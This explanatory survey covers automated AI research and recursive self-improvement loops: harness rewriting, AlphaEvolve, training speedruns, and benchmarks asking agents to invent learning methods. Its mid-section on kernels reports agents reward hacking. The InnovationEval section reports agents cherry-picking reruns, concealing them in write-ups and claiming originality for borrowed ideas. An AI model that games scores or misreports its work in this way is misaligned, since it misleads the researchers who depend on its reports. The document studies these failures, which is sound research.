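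In 8 days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Most of the useful changes concern search and memory. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. Smaller prompts cost less, so it could try more ideas on the same budget.

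Some of the other changes did less. One new rule was supposed to stop the agent from handing in a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed the agent's choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that failed every test case if a single one crashed. The fix was sensible, but it could have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research.

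### Luck and transfer

Seven accepted rewrites sounds like clear evidence of progress, but Chen and colleagues calculated how many a useless loop would accept. Suppose all 99 rewrites are exactly as good as the starting agent, and the grades differ only by luck. The first rewrite has a one-in-two chance of beating the starting agent. The second has a one-in-three chance of being the best of the three so far, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is

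1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

On these assumptions, a useless loop would accept seven or more changes about one time in ten. The three AIDE² runs accepted an average of 4.3, so the count alone is not evidence of improvement. The grade would also rise in a useless loop, because each new record is a luckier score than the last.

Tests that played no part in choosing the agents are therefore much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues ran four, comparing the starting agent, the versions from steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent:

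| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both evolved versions beat the starting agent on all four, which luck in the selection can't explain. The weather forecasting result is the most interesting because no selection task resembled it, but it comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The claim to have beaten two years of human work is weaker, because the result on FML-Bench is a tie and the production agent did no better than the starting agent on ALE-Bench. The second half of the run added little outside ALE-Bench.

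The agent's own reward hacking also became less common. Srikanth and colleagues asked each version to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The agent saw how fast a kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then tested the kernel in a real training run. They counted it as reward hacking if it looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in the training run. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent.

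The result is encouraging because nobody had selected for it. But there were only 38 cases, and the final agent and the production agent differ by just three. The definition also counts honest failures, such as a kernel that works well only at the size used in the test. One plausible cause is that whenever the final agent asks for code, it includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test which change was responsible.

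### Whether the improver got better

In the 8-day run, Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites. The research agent got better, but the production agent never changed, so the run was not recursive in the strict sense, despite the paper's title.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for recursion separately, in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent discovered at step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Each agent did three runs, starting from the same research agent and making 50 proposals per run. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the discovered agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied too much for this difference to be reliable. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive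 and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

Still, it is notable that an agent found by automated search could do the job about as well as a product that took people two years to build. But the comparison leaves out the run's starting agent, which matters most for recursion. If the step-47 agent were better at making improvements than the starting agent, the run would have increased that ability, even if the production agent was just as good.

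Most research in this area has a bigger gap. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies from before mid-October 2026 that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement:

| What the studies reported | Share |
|---|---|
| A test on tasks never used to choose between versions | 54 of 90 |
| Two or more independently tested runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 |
| An old and a new improver compared from the same start on the same budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 |

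The first two figures may be too high. An AI assistant made the first pass through the papers, and in a random sample that people checked, the shares were 45% and 14%, compared with 60% and 22% in the table. Many of the systems were never given the right test, so a low count doesn't mean they failed. Another 19 of the 26 studies compared improvers in some way, and the new one did better in most of these comparisons.

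The few proper tests of whether these systems get better at making improvements have had mixed results. MetaRSI compared an improver with its improved version by having each work on a copy of the same system, with the same budget. The original raised its copy's score by 4.9 points, and the improved version raised its copy's by 7.2. This is about as direct as evidence of recursion gets, though it covers only one step. In STOP, an earlier system that rewrites its own code for improving programs, the rewritten improver was better when it ran on GPT-4, but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Whether an improver can improve itself may therefore depend on the model it runs on.

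### Getting better only at the test

A loop can also overfit to its test. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite an agent's harness using the agent's results on a set of legal tasks, then tested the finished harness on three other office-work benchmarks.

| Harness | Legal tasks used for selection | Average on the other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
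| Unrestricted rewriting | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Rewriting with RRSI's limits | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Unrestricted rewriting did best on the tasks it was optimized on, but almost none of the gain carried over to other tasks, and the agent used more than twice as many tokens. RRSI allows fewer changes per proposal as the run goes on, and before scoring, a critic rejects rewrites that mention specific tasks or answers. The system first tests the unchanged harness several times to measure how much scores vary by chance, then rejects any rewrite that falls below the best score by more than that variation. A rewrite that needs more compute to run must improve the score by a matching amount. With these limits, the harness gained less on the tasks it was optimized on but much more on other tasks.

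The DGM has the same weakness in newer tests. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and compared it with their own system, ELITE, which improves its agents without testing them on programming tasks. Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, helped develop ELITE, which doesn't require the proofs that his earlier design did.

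In each round, ELITE's agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one on a separate copy of the same parent, compares the results, and writes a new version that combines the ideas that fit together. Simple automatic checks confirm that the program starts, can still call its tools, and has changed only what it's allowed to change.

| System | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
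|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The DGM used the 60 tasks in the first column to choose its agents, and it improved only on those tasks. ELITE did about as well there without having used them, and it also improved on the other two benchmarks. Without the automatic checks, however, ELITE's average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

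The original DGM experiment took two weeks and cost $22,000 in 2025. The rerun took less than two days and cost as much as a dinner, although it made only about 25 changes instead of 80 and used different tasks and a cheap model.

ELITE's progress was uneven. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted version raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points, with two declines along the way. A likely explanation is that the starting agent lacked obvious features that the model could add from its existing knowledge of good coding agents. A better starting harness leaves less room for improvement, but ELITE still raised the score on the 60 tasks from 71.7% to 83.3% when it started from mini-swe-agent, an established harness, with Claude Opus 5.5.

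### Designed variants and a fixed model

The DGM is named after Darwin, but unlike random biological mutations, its changes come from a model that analyzes a specific failure and reasons about how to prevent it.

AIDE²'s outer loop made 99 yes-or-no decisions, which amount to at most 99 bits of selection, by the same accounting used to bound natural selection. That is enough to specify about twelve characters of code, so nearly everything in the seven accepted rewrites came from the model's knowledge and reasoning. Selection filtered out the model's mistakes. There were many of these, since about half of the DGM's child agents could no longer edit code.

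The same reliance on the model limits how much a new harness can help. It can help a model use what it knows, but it doesn't change the weights. In another experiment, Xia and colleagues improved a harness with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised that model's score on a set of command-line tasks from 64.6% to 78.7%. The same harness raised the score of the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only from 11.2% to 14.6%.

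A poor harness can hide a lot of a model's ability. The DGM's starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the harness that the DGM developed using the older model, the newer one scored 59.5%. But the gains don't always carry over between models. The harness developed with o3-mini on Polyglot raised both Claude models' scores by only a little over one point.

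A good harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On the algorithm contests, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE²'s final harness scored 1858, while Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5 with the starting harness scored 1796 on the same budget. But on the machine learning contests, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

To raise the limit that its model sets on its capabilities, an agent would have to change the model as well as its own code. Zhang and colleagues note that the DGM could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this for later because each test would then require a training run.

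## Automated search for faster training

A faster training method frees compute on every later training run, and a laboratory can use that compute for a larger model or more experiments. Engineers have always looked for such methods. Since 2025, AI systems have found some too, using the same kind of loop that improves harnesses but applying it to the code that trains the next model.

### AlphaEvolve

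Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person gives it a description of the problem, a working program (often a naive one) and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It draws some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt along with the description.
2. A language model proposes an edit. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a slower one to produce better ones.
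3. A computer runs the edited program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. If the program is correct and scores well, it joins the database and can become the starting point for later edits.

A database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill up with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One is to run several separate populations, called islands. The other, MAP-Elites, groups programs by traits such as length and keeps the best in each group. A 10-line program that scores 72 can then survive alongside a 40-line program that scores 80, in case the shorter one proves a better starting point for new programs.

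*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, though the loop's mutations, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, are not random.

### How 23% became 1%

AlphaEvolve's best-known result for training concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices. Gemini's matrices are too large for a chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and loads a few at a time. For two n × n matrices and tiles of b × b, the chip has to fetch about

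2n³ / b

numbers from slow memory. With n = 4,096, doubling the tile width from 128 to 256 cuts this from about 1.07 billion numbers to 0.54 billion. But each tile then takes up four times as much fast memory, and at some point the tiles no longer fit. The best size depends on the chip and on the shapes of the matrices.

Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the tiles, and AlphaEvolve searched for better rules. It selected rules using half of the matrix shapes, and the researchers used the other half to check that the new rules worked on other shapes too. Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, reported that the kernel became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

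The two figures together imply how much of the training time the kernel used. If the kernel takes up a share f of the time and now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × f.

For the saving to be 1%, f must be about 5.3%. The other 95% of the time went to work that AlphaEvolve didn't optimize in this search, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5.3%. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1% each.

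AlphaEvolve also wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while half of its processors sit idle, and no other job can then use them. The new rule matches jobs to machines to waste less capacity, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, equivalent to adding 7,000 machines for every million. This helps everything that Google runs, whereas the kernel helps only some training.

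*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses, including circuit design and improving code that a compiler has already optimised. In all of them a computer can measure the result, but people still have to decide what it should measure, which can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

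In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models found a way to train Gemini models faster, but this feedback loop is weak. A 1% saving in training time allows 1% more training, which makes the next Gemini barely better at proposing code edits. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

### Agents that run Gemini experiments

On Google DeepMind's podcast of 19 November 2026, the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI agents control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and run experiments with it. This goes further than giving AI one well-defined problem at a time. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), the agents choose the experiments and manage the budgets. The company does not reward the agents' written reasoning during training. This is meant to keep the reasoning honest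 enough for people to check an agent's plans before the agent acts.

Kavukcuoglu also said that a full loop, in which systems produce one generation after another without people, is still far off. Ten days later he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had contributed to Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. Google has not disclosed the agents' share of the compute or how much of the improvement came from automated research (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, 2026).

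Google's release schedule doesn't fill that gap. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Models in one family can share most of their development, so four releases in five weeks don't mean four rounds of improvement. Google's figures on code have a similar weakness. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that one complicated migration went six times faster than a year earlier. But engineers still review the code, and much of a research project's time is spent waiting for training runs.

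Kavukcuoglu's statements are good evidence that agents do real work on Gemini, but they don't indicate whether that work makes progress 5% or 50% faster. Smaller public experiments are much more informative about what such agents find.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent run training experiments overnight. The agent edits the file that defines and trains a small language model, then trains the model for exactly five minutes. If the loss on unseen text falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries something else. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

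The agent isn't supposed to change the data or the scoring code. The score is also measured per byte of text instead of per token, because an agent could otherwise lower the loss just by dividing the text into smaller tokens, which are easier to predict. The person writes the agent's instructions in plain English.

Karpathy left an agent working on a 12-layer model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Some corrected oversights, such as a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, and others adjusted the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

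With 700 attempts, some changes will look good by luck, so Karpathy tested the successful ones together on a model with 24 layers. They cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction on code he had already tuned by hand. The agent's individual ideas were unremarkable, but it could test 700 of them without a person doing the work.

However, the five-minute limit favours changes that help early in training, and an idea that helps only after several hours would look useless.

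### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has a longer history, and most of its contributors are people. The goal is to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on a set of web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. The original model was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights.

Karpathy's code took 45 minutes in May 2024. The record was just under 3 minutes by January 2025 and 1.43 minutes by March 2026. The time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and about twofold in the next fourteen, though each remaining second was presumably harder to remove.

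METR classified all 77 speedrun records up to March 2026, set by 36 contributors, by how original the idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas sped up training by a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs by a further factor of only about 1.5, which together give the total speed-up of 31. Many shallow records used something other people had already built. For example, switching to a new software library for attention cut the training time from 7.2 minutes to 5.0, a larger proportional saving than the speedrun's most famous invention achieved.

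Keller Jordan invented Muon, an optimizer that cut the record training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Ordinary training can update a weight matrix strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Muon evens out the updates across directions.

People set nearly all of the records. By April 2026, the official history credited four to AI agents. That count understates what agents can do, because capable ones arrived after people had found the easy savings. On the other hand, the agents had 45 minutes' worth of published human improvements to learn from, and the history leaves out failed attempts. We can't tell from it whether an agent starting from the 2024 code would have invented Muon.

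*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published in June 2025, tested a much easier skill. An agent received the code behind one record and had to reproduce the next. Its score was the share of the human speed-up it recovered. If people had cut the training time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it to 9.5, it scored 25%. The agents recovered less than a fifth of the speed-up without hints, and less than half on average even with hints that described the improvement.

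Those agents used models from early 2025, and the result is badly out of date. Anthropic gives its models a related test, to make the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible on an ordinary processor. One of the company's founders, Jack Clark, lists the results in *Automating AI Research*:

| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
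| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

Anthropic expects a human researcher to take four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up. The models have clearly become very good at this. But a 52× speed-up is possible only because the starting code is slow. Karpathy's agent saved 11% on code that one expert had tuned, and AlphaEvolve saved 1% on a system that many of Google's engineers had worked on for years. A laboratory's training code is much more like Google's than like the code in Anthropic's test.

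### Whether small gains survive at scale

Most of these experiments use tiny models because large ones cost too much to train hundreds of times. A change that makes a tiny model train faster can help a large model equally, less, or more. Researchers measure the gain by how much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks with compute C as

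old method: C^(−α)  new method: C^(−β)

where C is measured in units of some small starting budget at which both methods do equally well. The old method then needs C^(β/α) to match the new one, so the gain is

C^(β/α − 1).

If β is 10% larger than α, the new method has no advantage at the starting budget, a 1.26× advantage with ten times the compute, and about a 4× advantage with a million times the compute. If α and β are equal, any advantage the new method has at the start stays the same at every scale. If β is smaller, the advantage shrinks as compute grows.

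Muon's advantage seems to shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared carefully tuned optimizers in 2025. The best of the new ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as efficient as the standard AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Developers still found Muon worthwhile on much larger models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used it for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, after adding a fix for values in the attention layers that grew out of control at larger scale. That problem doesn't arise in a three-minute speedrun, so the speedrun's participants had no reason to look for a fix.

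The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is an example of an improvement whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Removing important innovations from small models one at a time accounted for less than a factor of 10, and other innovations in the literature added at most another factor of 10. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 brought the total to 6,930×, most of it from the switch to transformers. The extrapolation is long, but the difference from the small-scale results is large enough to take seriously.

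An automated search that uses only small models could therefore reject an architecture as important as the transformer and keep a change whose benefit fades as models grow. The obvious remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and compare how the benefits change with size. If each size needs ten times the compute of the last, testing at three sizes takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 times the compute of the smallest test alone. Laboratories can do this for the best few ideas, but not for all 700.

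### Better data or better models

A search can also cover training data, which mattered more than the model in one experiment. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to much larger and more carefully filtered ones.

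Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because each model had learned from different text and comparing their losses would have been misleading. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and better model recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

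If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, which would give 512× over six years. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but if important gains appear only at large scale, small experiments should find a lower total. GPT-4's training took about two million times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment.

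Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. Data filtering probably helps small models most, because junk text takes up more of their limited capacity. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. The choice of test may also have made improvements in data look more important. Some recent filters use a classifier to predict which text will improve a model's performance. If developers judge that performance on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, the filter is partly selecting text that raises test scores.

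The result still matters for automation. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by changing the mixture, training a model and testing it. Agents could do a great deal of this without inventing anything like a transformer. The experiment did not test whether text written by models can keep expanding the supply of training data.

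### Minutes, days and months

The cycle time depends on which part of the process one counts:

| Level | Time |
|---|---|
| One experiment on a tiny model | 1.4 minutes in the speedrun, 5 minutes in autoresearch |
| One search | About two days for Karpathy's agent, days for AlphaEvolve's kernel |
| A new large model that benefits | Months |

AlphaEvolve made the middle level much faster, since Google's engineers would have needed months to optimise the kernel by hand. The bottom level is harder to speed up. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a single chip could complete one of Patel and Han's largest runs in about seven hours. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 of these chips 29 days, before any reinforcement learning or safety testing.

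Engineers can put a faster kernel into a training run that has already started, because it does the same arithmetic in less time, but a new architecture or a better data mixture usually has to wait for the next run. The search for these improvements gets better only when a more capable model starts proposing the edits.

Faster search increases the number of improvements that are ready when the next training run begins. If a laboratory starts that run with thirty independent improvements that each cut compute by 1%, instead of three, it needs 26% less compute for the same model instead of 3% less. The effect on the length of the cycle can be much smaller. If a search takes two days and producing a new model takes another 120, making the search instantaneous would shorten the cycle by less than 2%.

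## Tests of whether AI can discover new learning methods

The automated searches for faster training mostly found better settings and faster code, while people invented Muon and the transformer. Loops such as AlphaEvolve and AIDE² also start from a score that somebody chose, so their success doesn't show whether AI can come up with new ideas about how models should learn. In October 2026 Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests this directly. An AI agent must invent a learning method as good as one that people recently invented, without having seen theirs.

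### SDPO, the method to match

The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. SDPO corrects a weakness of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO gives every token in a failed solution the same penalty. If a 200-token program fails because of one wrong symbol, training also discourages the 199 correct tokens.

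SDPO finds the wrong symbol by having the model look at its answer again with hindsight:

1. The model, acting as the student, writes several answers to a question.
2. A computer checks the answers and returns feedback, such as an error message with the input that caused it. If one of the answers was right, it becomes part of the feedback on the wrong ones.
3. The same model, now acting as the teacher, receives the question and the feedback. It goes through the student's answer and calculates how probable each token is in light of the feedback.
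4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers up to n, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." Each possible token then gets a score:

A = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1. A is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, so training makes the plus sign less likely. If the student gave a closing bracket at that point a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.88, its A is +2.4. Elsewhere the teacher agrees with the student, so A is near zero and training changes little.

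The feedback does the job that search does in AlphaZero. It makes the model temporarily better, and training makes the improvement last.

On 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. But SDPO works only if the model can interpret the feedback. It did only slightly better than GRPO on small models, and did worse on one with 1.5 billion weights.

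### What the agents found

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training, and they couldn't look it up because they worked in a sandbox without internet access. The agents had to do the whole project themselves, from coming up with the idea to analysing the results. In the SDPO paper, a typical run took about six hours on four GPUs. If Epoch's runs were similar, each agent had enough GPU time for about 125.

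Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. On the programming problems above, 15% of SDPO's lead over GRPO would be 1.1 percentage points, or one to two problems out of 131. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods.

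Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

Picking the best of several runs in this way can produce a convincing result. The error ranges in the SDPO paper suggest that scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The best of ten such runs would, on average, score about 1.9 points above the method's true average, which is a quarter of SDPO's lead over GRPO.

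The agents also presented their methods as more original than they were. Fable 5 and Sol barely acknowledged the work they had drawn on, even where their reasoning showed that they knew about it. Building on earlier work is normal, and people did it with SDPO within three months. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) describes a hybrid that trains on correct answers with GRPO and on wrong ones with SDPO.

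Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, but they still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still did not match the original result.

SDPO is fragile, which makes these failures easier to understand. In its simplest version, the teacher always has the student's latest weights, and training eventually becomes unstable. Hübotter and colleagues got only 36.1% from that version, worse than GRPO. Freezing the teacher at its starting weights gave 48.8%, and letting it change slowly gave slightly more. An agent that tried the simplest version, or tested the idea on a very small model to save compute, could reasonably conclude that it doesn't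 work. The agents may have lacked the judgment researchers need to tell whether a bad result comes from a bad idea or a bad implementation.

### How much two failed attempts can show

SDPO is a success that people chose to publish. Many human projects also use thousands of GPU-hours and find nothing, but they don't become benchmark targets. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same budget and starting code and count how many found something as good as SDPO, and the number would probably be small.

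A large laboratory could also benefit from an agent that rarely succeeds. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding an improvement as large as SDPO's, two attempts will both fail 81% of the time, but 100 attempts should produce about ten successes. At 3,000 GPU-hours each, 100 attempts would occupy 10,000 chips for 30 hours. The misleading reports matter so much because the agent would claim success in all 100 write-ups, and the laboratory would have to find the ten or so that were real.

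The result also depends on the models, the harness and the choice of target. The agents might have done better or worse if the target had been a method for pretraining or managing memory instead of one for reinforcement learning. Each repeat of the test needs a new secret target, because later models' training data will include descriptions of the old one.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Two attempts at one method can't establish how far away automation is, but they show that these models couldn't be relied on to do such a project. A shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain this, because models had trouble even when they knew the answer.

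An earlier benchmark, *ResearchGym* (2026), gives some sense of the progress. It also withheld the central method of published papers, and an agent using GPT-5 beat the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 runs. However, each run had at most 24 hours on a single GPU, less than a hundredth of InnovationEval's compute budget.

### Changing the settings or the algorithm

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a training method agents choose to change. They collected ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and gave an agent four hours on one B300 chip to improve each algorithm. They then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test that the agent couldn't run.

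A useless model scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Between the original and perfection, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (p − b)

where x is the new result, b is the original one and p is perfection. The best submission on one task raised a model's accuracy at following instructions from 42.4% to 62.2%, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 19.8/57.6 = 0.41.

The 290 attempts had an average score of 0.166, and 124 of them made the algorithm worse. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores understate how well the systems did, because a perfect score is impossible on some of the tasks. On one task, it would require predicting every token of a set of Wikipedia articles with certainty. Chi and colleagues also have no human scores for comparison.

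Of 263 submissions, 141 adjusted only the training run, for example its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by altering the loss function or adding a new training signal. These scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the first group. Excluding one game-playing task narrows the gap to 0.182 against 0.128. Stronger systems also changed the learning method more often, so the gap doesn't show how much a given system would gain by doing so.

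Asking a model to think longer made it much more likely to change the learning algorithm. At the lowest setting for reasoning effort, 8% of submissions changed it, compared with 64% at the highest. The average score also rose, from 0.094 to 0.196. Evidently these models could often work on the algorithm but didn't do so by default.

Even the best submissions mostly applied known methods in new places. In the game-playing task, the original code used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of the test boards. Some agents instead used a program to calculate the best moves for many boards and trained the model to imitate them, which raised the score to 100%. Another task called for combining 72 image models, and the original code averaged their weights. One agent made its test of each combination about 500 times faster, then used the extra trials to learn how much each model should count. This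 is good engineering, and many published papers contribute less. But the imitation method used in the game-playing task only works when a person or program can already find the right moves.

### Research without a score

Most research questions don't come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to Huxiu, one question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question.

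| Criterion | Chatbot personality | Fault detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Both overall grades are clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering without help, ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, and proposed directions much like those of the human authors. Originality received the highest grade in the table.

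The agents mainly failed at judging and managing their own work. They tested promising hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

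The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. In the *Nature* article that Huxiu republished, some experts said that a stricter harness would fix some of the problems. But Kirgis and colleagues had already repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all of the same failures appeared. This makes the harness a less likely cause, though both harnesses could share a weakness.

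The AI Scientist is a system that carries out research projects from idea to manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. This is weak evidence that AI can discover new learning methods, because the workshop accepts 70% of submissions and the system's developers had submitted three papers. If each paper had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. Peer review is also unreliable for human work. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

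### Where the agents beat experts

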